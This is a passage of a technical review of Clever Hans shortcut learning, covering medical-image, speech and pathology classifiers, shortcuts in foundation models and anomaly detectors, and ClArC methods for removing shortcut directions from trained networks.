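When the rates were equal, the networks did about equally well inside and outside the two hospitals. When the rates were unequal, they did better inside and worse outside. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut and did not merely encode it.

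Attribution only illustrated this finding. The researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital, which it did correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. But on average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would not remove the shortcut. Because the heatmaps came from the hospital network, they can't establish which cues the pneumonia network used.

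Similar differences can exist within one hospital. A network identified with 100% accuracy whether portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

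### COVID-19 and the letters on the X-ray

Many early COVID-19 classifiers were trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this design with DenseNet-121, using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from NIH. The network did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

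Simpler networks had the same problem. The original network still had it when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first dataset, even though both classes of Spanish images came from the same region.

The drop in performance showed that something was wrong, and attribution then helped identify the cues. The researchers used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows added for publication, and the edges of the image.

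The researchers also looked for cues by training generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs, but they also often added or removed side markers and altered the image borders.

The researchers then tested the side markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's odds more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These results come from individual images, so they show that such cues can change the network's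 output but not how often they determine a diagnosis.

A heatmap that highlights the lungs doesn't rule out a shortcut. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a classifier by Bassi and Attux whose LRP heatmaps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important, although their experiments still pointed to bias in the dataset. A shortcut may also have no specific location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each check for one kind of shortcut, and found that image sharpness and contrast could separate positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither could in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

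Testing at another hospital can miss shortcuts too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from both datasets. If COVID-19 is more common in the same sex at both hospitals, a classifier could use sex as a shortcut without losing accuracy at the second. Differences in how patients were positioned also carried over from one dataset to the other.

### Rulers and patches beside skin lesions

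There is less evidence for skin-lesion classifiers. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) summarises work in which convolutional networks predicted cancer from rulers or skin tone instead of the form of the lesion. A network could learn to associate rulers with cancer if doctors more often measure lesions that worry them. It could also learn to associate coloured patches on the skin with harmless lesions if the patches appear mainly beside them.

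Rulers and patches are visible without a heatmap and easy to edit. One can paste the patch onto pictures of cancers and count how many answers change to "harmless", with a shuffled patch as the control. Pahde and colleagues inserted a timestamp into lesion pictures, and their results suggest that such a mark can do serious damage. Skin tone is harder to edit convincingly, so comparing accuracy between groups of patients is a more practical first check.

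### The outline of the brain

Brain scans usually go through several programs before a classifier receives them, and these programs can introduce shortcuts, as the padding did in the aeroplane photographs. A common first step is skull-stripping, in which software removes everything except the brain. In *Pfungst and Clever Hans*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, using MRI scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a widely used research collection.

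The researchers tested whether the network relied on texture inside the brain by reducing the scans to pure black and white, which removes most of the texture and keeps the outline. Networks trained on these images did about as well, so texture hardly mattered. LRP heatmaps suggested that the networks relied instead on brain volume and on features introduced by skull-stripping.

Attribution contributed directly to this discovery, because the heatmaps identified the cues and the altered scans supported that interpretation. But a black-and-white scan keeps both the shape of the brain and the edge of the software's cut, so accuracy on such scans can't show how much the classifier relied on each.

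Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, classified tumours with high accuracy using no information about the tumour itself. An MRI scan is a stack of flat slices, and they propose that radiologists left a cue to the tumour type when they chose which slices to include. For example, if one type of tumour usually grows near the base of the brain, a slice from that height would suggest that type even with the tumour hidden. This test doesn't depend on attribution, and a heatmap might have been hard to interpret because the height of a slice affects the whole picture.

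### Silence in speech recordings

Hiding the relevant evidence can also reveal Clever Hans behaviour in classifiers of sound. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) examined the Pitt corpus, a collection of recordings of people describing a picture. Classifiers detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts alone. The same methods reached about 80% on other datasets or after the Pitt recordings were preprocessed.

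Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for the same problem in five other collections. They joined the parts of each recording in which a program detected no speech and trained a classifier on these alone. The table gives results for one of their three sets of sound features, computed by the speech model wav2vec 2.0. The scores are weighted F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Each test set contained about a fifth of the speakers.

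| Dataset | Task | Test speakers, approx. | Full recording | Silence only | Silence, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired speech) | 3 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 55 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 22 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 7 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| UCLASS | Place of recording | 26 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

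Jouaiti and Ma conclude that classifiers often do as well on silence as on the full recording, but the strength of the evidence varies between datasets. In the depression data, about 76% of participants were not depressed, so a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66. A score of 0.74 is only modestly better. For MDVR-KCL, silence was much less useful than speech. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so its results concern where the recordings were made, not a diagnosis.

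TORGO provides the clearest case of a classifier making a diagnosis from silence, but three test speakers are too few to support a precise score. Jouaiti and Ma also cite earlier work in which dysarthria classifiers trained on TORGO often learned features of the recording environment. The score fell from 0.90 to 0.71 after noise removal, which is consistent with that earlier work, but the noise filter may also have removed faint breathing, which could carry real information about the speaker.

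For TORGO, Jouaiti and Ma computed Shapley values after the shortcut had been discovered. These values divide a prediction among its features by averaging each feature's effect over many combinations of the others. Features related to loudness ranked highest, and these can depend on how far the speaker sits from the microphone. But when the researchers equalised the loudness of the recordings, the score for silence was 0.92, compared with 0.90 before. Other features became important instead, so removing the plausible cue identified through attribution did not remove the shortcut. Jouaiti and Ma did not test the classifiers on patients from another clinic, so the loss of accuracy in practice remains unknown.

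### Why medicine yields so many cases

A site becomes a shortcut when its data look different and its patients have different disease rates. If two hospitals had equal rates, $p$ and $q$ in the formula would be equal, and predicting disease from the hospital alone would give an AUROC of 0.5. If the rates differed but the images were indistinguishable, a network could not use the difference. Both conditions are common in medicine. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines used for patients too unwell to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Labelling can widen the gap in rates. Zech and colleagues note that their Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

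Small datasets make both conditions more likely. The positive images in the first COVID-19 dataset came from only 262 patients, so researchers had to take negative examples from other sources. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) warns of confounding when the two classes come from separate sources. It also describes a CT classifier whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on a different dataset. Small test sets make such failures harder to measure, as with the 39 pneumonia images from Indiana and the three speakers from TORGO.

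*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out that more data won't necessarily help if it has the same structure. It also names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review found few clinically usable COVID-19 imaging models a year into the pandemic.

### When the cue comes from the disease

Some cues are medically related to the diagnosis but still make a classifier useless. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors may insert a tube to drain it. Zech and colleagues point out that many of the NIH X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a chest tube, which is easier to detect than the condition.

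Suppose an archive has 100 X-rays of pneumothorax and 80 of them show a chest tube. A classifier that detects only tubes finds 80 of the 100 cases, and it may do equally well on another hospital's archive, because doctors there also treat the condition with tubes. Among 100 new patients in an emergency department, none of whom has a tube yet, it finds no cases. Testing at a second hospital would not reveal this problem, but measuring accuracy separately on patients without tubes would.

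Judging whether a cue is valid requires knowing the order of events and the classifier's purpose. The tube is inserted after the diagnosis, so it can't help a doctor who is trying to make one. It would be a valid cue for someone searching old records for treated patients. A portable scanner is less clear-cut, because its use indicates that a patient is very ill before anyone has looked at the X-ray. But the doctor who ordered the scan already knows that, so a classifier that repeats it doesn't provide the new information the X-ray was meant to give.

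Interpreting relevance along the outline of the brain requires knowledge of both anatomy and software. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so its shape is a legitimate sign of the disease, but skull-stripping can also leave an artificial edge there. One could process the same scans with several skull-stripping programs and check whether the classifier's answers change, since any change would come from the software and not the patient's brain.

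ICT Health's *AI cancer prediction models may rely on visual shortcuts* (2026) describes a University of Warwick study of more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer. The models predicted biomarkers, such as mutations, from microscope images, and their accuracy often depended on correlated features in the tissue instead of direct signs of the biomarker. For example, tumours that look aggressive may often have a certain mutation. The aggressive appearance is real and matters for treatment, but it can't replace a test for the mutation in patients who have one without the other. One way to check a classifier is to compare patients whose tumours look equally aggressive. If it can't distinguish those with the mutation from those without it, it has only been measuring how aggressive the tumour looks.

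## Do models trained without labels show Clever Hans behaviour?

Researchers have found Clever Hans behaviour in several widely used models trained without labels. Such a flaw can spread further than a flaw in a single classifier, because many developers take a foundation model that someone else has trained on broad data and add a small classifier for their own task. If the foundation model responds strongly to written text, every classifier built on it may as well.

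A model trained without labels has no class score, so attribution has to explain its other outputs. A foundation model turns each image $x$ into a list of numbers $\Phi(x)$, its representation, and the similarity of two images is the dot product of their representations. The similarity is right for the wrong reason if two horse photographs count as similar because both have a copyright tag. An anomaly detector learns from normal examples and gives a high score to anything unlike them. It is right for the wrong reason if it flags a scratched bottle because of the background.

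### Explaining a similarity

A tag in one image can make it similar to another image only if the other image contains something that matches the tag. In *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) therefore extended LRP to BiLRP, which assigns relevance to pairs of features, one from each image.

The small network used earlier to explain LRP has hidden units $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 3x_2)$, where $x_1$ is horse shape and $x_2$ is the tag. If these units form the representation, a tagged horse (1, 2) becomes (3, 7) and a tagged car (0, 2) becomes (2, 6). Their similarity is 3 × 2 + 7 × 6 = 48.

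BiLRP runs LRP on each unit separately. In the horse picture, the shape contributes 1 to each unit, and the tag contributes 2 to $h_1$ and 6 to $h_2$. In the car picture, the tag again contributes 2 and 6. BiLRP multiplies the two pictures' contributions for each unit and adds the products. This gives 2 × 2 + 6 × 6 = 40 for the pair of tags, and 1 × 2 + 1 × 6 = 8 for the horse's shape with the car's tag. The table compares the tagged horse with three other pictures.

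| Second picture | Similarity | Shape with shape | Shape with tag | Tag with tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another tagged horse (1, 2) | 58 | 2 | 16 | 40 |
| Untagged horse (1, 0) | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Tagged car (0, 2) | 48 | 0 | 8 | 40 |

The model correctly rates the two tagged horses as similar, but 40 of the 58 points come from the tags. As a result, it rates a tagged horse as more similar to a tagged car than to an untagged horse.

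For a whole network, the formula is

$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_m \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_m, x) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_m, x')$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies the relevance of every pixel in one image by that of every pixel in the other. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the results add up to the similarity. Two images of 224 × 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pixel pairs, so researchers group the pixels into patches and draw lines between the patches that contribute most.

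Eberle and colleagues checked the method on a network they had trained to copy a handwritten similarity rule, so they knew which pairs mattered. BiLRP with the gamma rule gave better explanations than BiLRP without it, a simpler version closely related to gradient times input. BiLRP still has the weaknesses of heatmaps, so a bright pair of tags needs the same follow-up test as a bright tag in a single image.

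### X-rays with writing on them

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) applied BiLRP to four foundation models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, a preprint later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. One of the models was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions.

One experiment recreated the design of early COVID-19 studies. All the positive X-rays came from a GitHub collection, and most of the negative ones came from NIH. A linear classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's representation had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes, but only 75.2% on the GitHub images alone. It classified all 45 negative NIH test images correctly but misclassified 10 of the 25 negative GitHub images as positive.

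BiLRP showed that pairs of COVID-positive X-rays were similar largely because of written annotations in both images. Heatmaps of the downstream classifier also highlighted annotations, usually in the top right corner for negative images. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that the classifier misjudged the negative GitHub images because their annotations differed from those on the NIH images.

The accuracy figures don't establish this explanation. Since 2,552 of the 2,720 negative training images came from NIH, the classifier could have used any sign of an image's source. Editing the annotations, as DeGrave and colleagues did with side markers, would test whether the writing was responsible.

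### Logos on trucks and people holding fish

The other three models were CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by giving similar representations to two altered versions of the same photograph, such as two crops. Kauffmann and colleagues used each model's representation to train linear classifiers for 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish from ImageNet. They compared these classifiers with a network of the same design trained on labels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

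| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, with people | Fish, without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Trained on labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

BiLRP showed that CLIP matched garbage trucks by a logo in the bottom left corner. The researchers then added a similar logo to all 400 truck test pictures. CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points, and 55.1% of its errors were "garbage truck" predictions, compared with less than 15% for the other models. The other models' accuracy barely changed, so the logo did not simply make the trucks harder to recognise.

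In the fish pictures, CLIP responded to the faces of people holding the fish, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded to their bodies. To test the effect, the researchers selected pictures with people and weighted them so that a person's presence no longer helped predict the kind of fish. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points for Barlow Twins and 3.6 for SimCLR. More than 70% of these two models' errors were in the six classes where people were most common, compared with 55.4% for the network trained on labels.

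This evidence is weaker than the logo test because it comes from comparing different pictures instead of edited copies of the same ones, so some of the loss may reflect harder pictures. The network trained on labels lost 4.3 points on fish without people, more than Barlow Twins lost.

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these shortcuts come less from correlations in the data than from biases built into the model and its training. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, which written text and faces make easier. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise two crops as the same picture. A person in the centre is enough for that, so training does little to make the models represent the fish.

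The differences between the models fit this account, but they don't isolate the cause. CLIP differed from the other models in its training data, which was pictures and captions from the internet, as well as in its objective. If captions often repeat the words in a picture, the data itself contains that correlation. Anomaly detectors allow a cleaner test because researchers can change the model and keep the data the same.

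### How an anomaly detector comes to depend on noise

The argument about built-in preferences goes back to an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020). It examined three kinds of detector on MVTec, a collection of pictures of industrial products and materials with and without defects. One was a kernel density estimator, which scores a picture by its distance from the training pictures. This detector identified damaged wood with an AUROC of 94.7%, but an example heatmap highlighted the wood grain more strongly than the small holes that were the defect.

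To measure this mismatch, they defined a Clever Hans score as the AUROC minus the similarity between the heatmap and a map of the true defect, both in percent. The score for wood was 62.6, so the heatmap's similarity to the true defect was only about 32%. The score can also flag a useless detector. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, so a detector that guesses would score 50 if its heatmap missed every defect.

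The reason for the error is mathematical. In data with many dimensions, the distances between pairs of pictures become nearly equal. The detector's score is then approximately

$$o(x) \approx \lVert x - \bar x \rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

where $\bar x$ is the average training picture. The grain runs differently in every piece of wood and largely disappears from the average, so even undamaged wood differs from the average along its grain. More training pictures would make the average more precise without solving this problem.

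The other detectors had different weaknesses. An autoencoder, which scores a picture by its reconstruction error, correctly flagged a contaminated bottle but responded to fine details at the bottle's edge instead of the contamination. Averaging the three detectors' scores gave a lower AUROC than the best detector alone, but the combined heatmaps overlapped more often with the true defects.

The 2024 study tested what happens when such a detector's wrong reason disappears. Its main detector, D2Neighbors, scores a picture by its squared distance to the nearest training pictures. The researchers used the five MVTec categories in which it worked well. They also split its score between coarse and fine patterns in the picture. If $u$ is a training picture and the $v_k$ are wave patterns of increasing fineness, at right angles to each other and of length 1, then

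$$\lVert x - u \rVert^2 = \sum_k \big(v_k^\top (x - u)\big)^2$$

Most of the relevance lay on the defects, but a noticeable share came from fine noise in the background.

Noise can matter so much because it adds up across all the pixels. Suppose a picture has 50,000 pixels, and noise makes each one differ from the nearest training picture by 0.05. The squared differences add up to 125. A scratch that changes 100 pixels by 0.5 adds only 25, so a threshold of 140 would separate a scratched bottle (150) from an undamaged one (125).

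Suppose the factory installs better software that removes noise from new pictures. The training pictures still have noise, so the noise term falls by roughly half, to 62.5. The scratched bottle scores 87.5 and passes as sound.

Kauffmann and colleagues simulated this by switching to a resizing method that smooths pictures as it shrinks them. The share of defective products that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%. They then changed how the detector measures distance, using the first or fourth power of each difference instead of the square. They also tested PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares features from a pretrained network.

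The next table gives F1 scores (the maximum is 1). The second column gives the scratch's share of the score in the calculation above.

| Detector | Scratch's share in example | Original resizing | Smoother resizing | Smoother resizing, blur layer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, first power | 2% | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, square | 17% | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth power | 95% | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
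| PatchCore | – | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Higher powers give more weight to a few large differences than to many small ones, and the average loss shrank as the power increased. The pictures were the same in each case, so this is good evidence that the detector's formula contributes to the problem. But after the change in resizing, the fourth power did better than the square only for some categories, such as capsules and wood, and did worse for bottles, pills and toothbrushes.

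Some of the loss may also come from keeping the old threshold. In the calculation, lowering it to 75 would separate the two bottles again. Kauffmann and colleagues instead added a layer that blurs every picture and retrained the detectors. This restored their performance in these five categories, but a similar blur could hide very fine scratches.

### How one representation affects many classifiers

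A downstream classifier can only use what the representation gives it. One common type, the linear support vector machine, scores a new picture by adding up its similarities to the training pictures $x_i$:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, k(x, x_i) + \theta$$

Here $k$ is the similarity, $\theta$ is a constant, and the weights $\alpha_i$ are positive for one class and negative for the other. Suppose the training pictures are a tagged horse with weight 1 and an untagged car with weight −1, and $\theta$ is 0. In the small example, a tagged car has a similarity of 48 to the horse and 0 to the untagged car, so its score is 48 and the classifier classifies it as a horse. Another developer who used the same representation to separate boats from trains would have the same problem if most of the boat pictures had tags.

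In *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, BIFOLD, the research institute of several of the researchers, attributes PubMedCLIP's reliance on text to CLIP, the model it started from. For this reason, BIFOLD calls foundation models a "single point of failure".

Repairing a model trained without labels can help many classifiers built on it. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the five feature maps that responded most to text from an early layer of CLIP. The accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP rose from 80.5% to 85.0% on pictures with a logo and stayed at about 85% on the original pictures. When they removed 20 feature maps instead, accuracy was 81.2% on both sets. The test covered only trucks, and a classifier that relies on text, such as one for road signs, might lose accuracy after the same repair.

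### Written text in CLIP and its relatives

CLIP can classify a picture without a trained downstream classifier, by choosing the class name from a list that best matches the picture. Text in the picture can change its answer here too. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes earlier work in which a handwritten label on an object made CLIP classify the object as whatever was written on the label.

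The problem also affects models other than the original CLIP. *Not What You Asked For* reports that the accuracy of 99 vision-language models fell by an average of 26% on SCAM, a benchmark of real photographs with misleading text. The paper also cites work that traced this sensitivity in CLIP to particular components in its later layers, which pass information about text to the final representation.

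Two projects try to suppress this response without retraining CLIP. *Dyslexify* (2025) locates the components responsible and switches them off when the model is in use. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) uses a sparse transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Its test images include sticky notes, neon signs and watermarks. This variety matters because a method developed on one style of lettering might miss another.

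### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathology foundation models turn microscope images of tissue into representations for tasks such as recognising cancer. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so the images also contain signs of where they were made. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten of these models on 2,000 small images of five cancer types from five medical centres.

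For each image $i$, they found the 50 images with the most similar representations. They then divided the number of neighbours with the same cancer type $y$ by the number from the same centre $c$, adding up over all images:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \mathbf{1}(y_j = y_i)}{\sum_i \sum_j \mathbf{1}(c_j = c_i)}$$

This robustness index is the ratio of neighbours that share the cancer type to neighbours that share the centre, so typical counts of 30 and 40 give 0.75. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than its predecessor Phikon, which scored 0.84.

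A model that scores above 1 can still encode which hospital an image came from. A linear classifier trained on one version of Virchow2's representation identified the hospital with 95.7% accuracy and the cancer type with 78.6%. For Phikon-v2, the figures were 99.3% and 83.0%.

These results show that the models encode the hospital. To find out whether a classifier used this information, de Jong and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the most common label among its neighbours. They examined its errors involving breast and colon cancer, for which they had images from all five hospitals. If the hospital made no difference, a fifth of the neighbours with the wrong label would come from the same hospital as the image. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest neighbours with the wrong label did, so similarity between images from the same hospital was contributing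 to wrong diagnoses.

The evidence for linear classifiers is less direct. A linear classifier was also more likely to misclassify images that the nearest-neighbour classifier often got wrong because of the centre. But some of these images may be difficult for any classifier.

Later work found the same problem in more models. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues tested 20 models and found none fully robust, with robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). Standardising the stain colours and correcting the representations for differences between centres did not eliminate the loss of performance across hospitals.

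The weakness also seems to come from the models more than from any one test set. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) measured 20 models on three benchmarks and found that the models' rankings correlated at about 0.90 across the benchmarks.

Training the foundation models further may help. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes an experiment on ten models using PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. On the same benchmark, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that every model improved, by 0.048 to 0.366, with scores approaching about 0.9. The models' ability to group images by biological class changed comparatively little. These scores can't be compared directly with de Jong and colleagues' ratios, which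 come from a different benchmark.

### Can there be a shortcut before there is a task?

One answer is no, because whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task, and a foundation model's developer may not know how the model will be used. For example, CLIP's response to text is useful for reading signs, and a response to people is useful for finding them in photographs. On this view, a general model should represent whatever distinguishes images, and the developer of each classifier should make sure the classifier ignores features irrelevant to its task.

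*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) found that the effect of traces left by cameras and image processing depends on how strongly those traces correlate with the task's labels. A classifier is unlikely to rely on traces that don't correlate with the labels, because they would do little to improve its predictions.

The opposite view is that a model's purpose can rule out some features before anyone chooses a specific task. An anomaly detector for bottles should find damaged bottles, so background noise is a wrong reason to flag one. Pathology models are meant to represent the patient's tissue, so they should not rely on the hospital's stain, which is irrelevant to every diagnosis.

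de Jong and colleagues consider the first answer and reject it for pathology. They doubt that developers can remove the hospital's influence afterwards without bias, because hospitals also treat different groups of patients. The directions for "hospital" and "high cancer risk" are therefore unlikely to be at right angles, and removing one would remove part of the other.

The second answer is more convincing for specialised models, whose possible tasks have a lot in common. For a general model such as CLIP, it makes more sense to call text a potential shortcut until someone chooses a task. Researchers can still measure in advance how easily a feature would become a shortcut. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) proposes training classifiers on sets of tissue slides with increasingly strong links between diagnosis and hospital. If accuracy falls only slightly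 even when the link is strong, the foundation model may encode the hospital without doing much harm.

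## How can a shortcut direction be removed from a trained classifier?

Once researchers know which direction in a network's activations represents a shortcut, they can edit the network so that its answers depend less on that direction. They could instead delete the tagged photographs and retrain from scratch, but that can take a lot of computation and discards the valid information in those photographs. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) introduced two such edits, under the name Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, the later version of their search of ImageNet. Researchers have since added two more methods to the ClArC family.

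### Fixing the value along the direction

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) inserts an extra step after one layer of the network, between the feature extractor and the head. Let $a$ be the activations for one input, $v$ the concept direction, scaled to length 1, and $z$ the average activations of examples without the artefact. The step replaces $a$ with

$$a' = a - v\,v^\top (a - z)$$

The product $v^\top(a - z)$ measures how far the input lies from the clean average along $v$. After the subtraction, every input has the same value along $v$ as the average clean example. Values in directions orthogonal to $v$ do not change. The head then computes the class scores with its original weights, so the method needs no retraining.

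P-ClArC assumes that adding the artefact to a picture raises the activations along $v$, and that the network encodes everything else at right angles to $v$. If both assumptions hold, clean pictures all have about the same value along $v$, and P-ClArC hardly changes their activations.

Anders and colleagues tried the method on the handwritten digits in which one digit sometimes had a distinctive colour. On coloured test images, the edited networks did better on average than the originals, although the benefit varied widely between digits. Removing a random direction lowered accuracy considerably, so the improvement depended on choosing the right direction.

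They also applied P-ClArC to a classifier for ISIC 2019, a collection of skin-lesion pictures in which coloured band-aids appear only beside harmless moles. At an intermediate layer, they added the band-aid direction to the activations of every picture. The average probability of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.30, and P-ClArC brought it back to 0.96. Much of this recovery follows from the formula, because fixing the value along $v$ cancels anything added along $v$, whatever $v$ represents. Anders and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also present heatmaps of three unaltered pictures, in which the edit at a deeper layer moved relevance from the band-aids to the moles.

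Borders and other artefacts with a fixed position were easier to remove by editing an earlier layer, while mannequin heads and bare torsos, which vary in position and shape, were easier to remove by editing a later one.

### What a projection leaves behind and what it takes away

The earlier example with two activations shows how both assumptions can fail. There, $a_1 = q + n$ and $a_2 = n$, where $q$ is 1 when the artefact is present and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is unrelated noise that is either 2 or −2. The best detector was (1, −1), but the artefact moves the activations along (1, 0). The clean average is (0, 0).

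Removing the detector's direction, (1, −1), gives

$$(q + n,\; n) \;\to\; \left(n + \tfrac{q}{2},\; n + \tfrac{q}{2}\right)$$

Half the artefact remains in the first activation, and the other half has moved into the second. Removing (1, 0) instead gives

$$(q + n,\; n) \;\to\; (0,\; n)$$

This deletes the artefact and everything else the first activation carried. The table shows how much the artefact changes four scores the later layers might compute.

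| Score | Before the edit | After removing (1, −1) | After removing (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1 - a_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_1$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $a_1 + a_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Removing (1, −1) solves the problem only for the score in the top row. The artefact still influences $a_1 + a_2$ as much as before, and it now also affects $a_2$, which it previously did not.

Removing (1, 0) avoids these failures but can worsen classification of clean pictures, because $n$ may matter for the task even though it is unrelated to the artefact. Suppose $n$ is 2 for horses and −2 for cars, and the "horse" score is $a_1$. Before the edit, clean horses score 2 and clean cars −2. Afterwards both score 0, so the classifier can no longer distinguish them. Removing (1, −1) would have left the clean pictures unchanged.

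P-ClArC faces this dilemma because it uses the same direction to measure the artefact and to subtract it. Using two directions would solve the problem in the example: measuring the artefact as $a_1 - a_2 = q$ and subtracting that amount along (1, 0) leaves $(n, n)$. This works perfectly only because the measurement recovers $q$ exactly, which may not happen with a real artefact.

Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, examined whether removing a shortcut direction from a trained network also removes useful information. They studied bright lamp reflections in pictures of skin lesions. Pictures without these reflections but with pale skin or white patches also had high values along the reflection direction, so removing it would remove information about the skin.

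Removing several directions at once can severely reduce a classifier's accuracy. Bareeva and colleagues generated pictures of ten kinds of bird and placed up to ten particular background objects beside birds of one kind. Removing all ten object directions with P-ClArC reduced a ResNet18's accuracy on clean pictures from 93.3% to 3.6%, which is worse than guessing.

### Retraining the later layers

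Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) adds the artefact instead of removing it. It uses the same formula as P-ClArC, except that $z$ is the average of examples with the artefact. During further training, it applies this step to examples of every class, so the artefact no longer predicts the label and training does little to reinforce the later layers' use of it. In their main tests of A-ClArC, Anders and colleagues applied the step to each training example with 50% probability. The layers up to the edit stay frozen, because the direction might otherwise come to represent something else.

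One can also add the artefact to the images themselves, in all classes, and train the network further. Anders and colleagues did this with the coloured digits. Before the further training, some of the original networks scored as low as about 10% when every test digit was coloured. Afterwards, every network scored almost as well on coloured digits as on the ordinary test set, where accuracy was about 99%.

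A-ClArC had mixed results on ImageNet artefacts. When the researchers pasted a puzzle pattern onto every test picture, the accuracy of a network given ordinary further training collapsed, while the A-ClArC network reached about 50%. A-ClArC made little difference for the rounded corners on pictures of stoles and the watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, which had barely affected the network before.

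A-ClArC changes the training data and relies on the network to respond as intended. Right-reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, introduced, penalises the network directly for using the direction. It takes the derivative that TCAV uses, which is the rate at which the class score $h$ changes along $v$, and adds its square to the training error:

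$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RR}}(x) = \big(\nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v\big)^2$$

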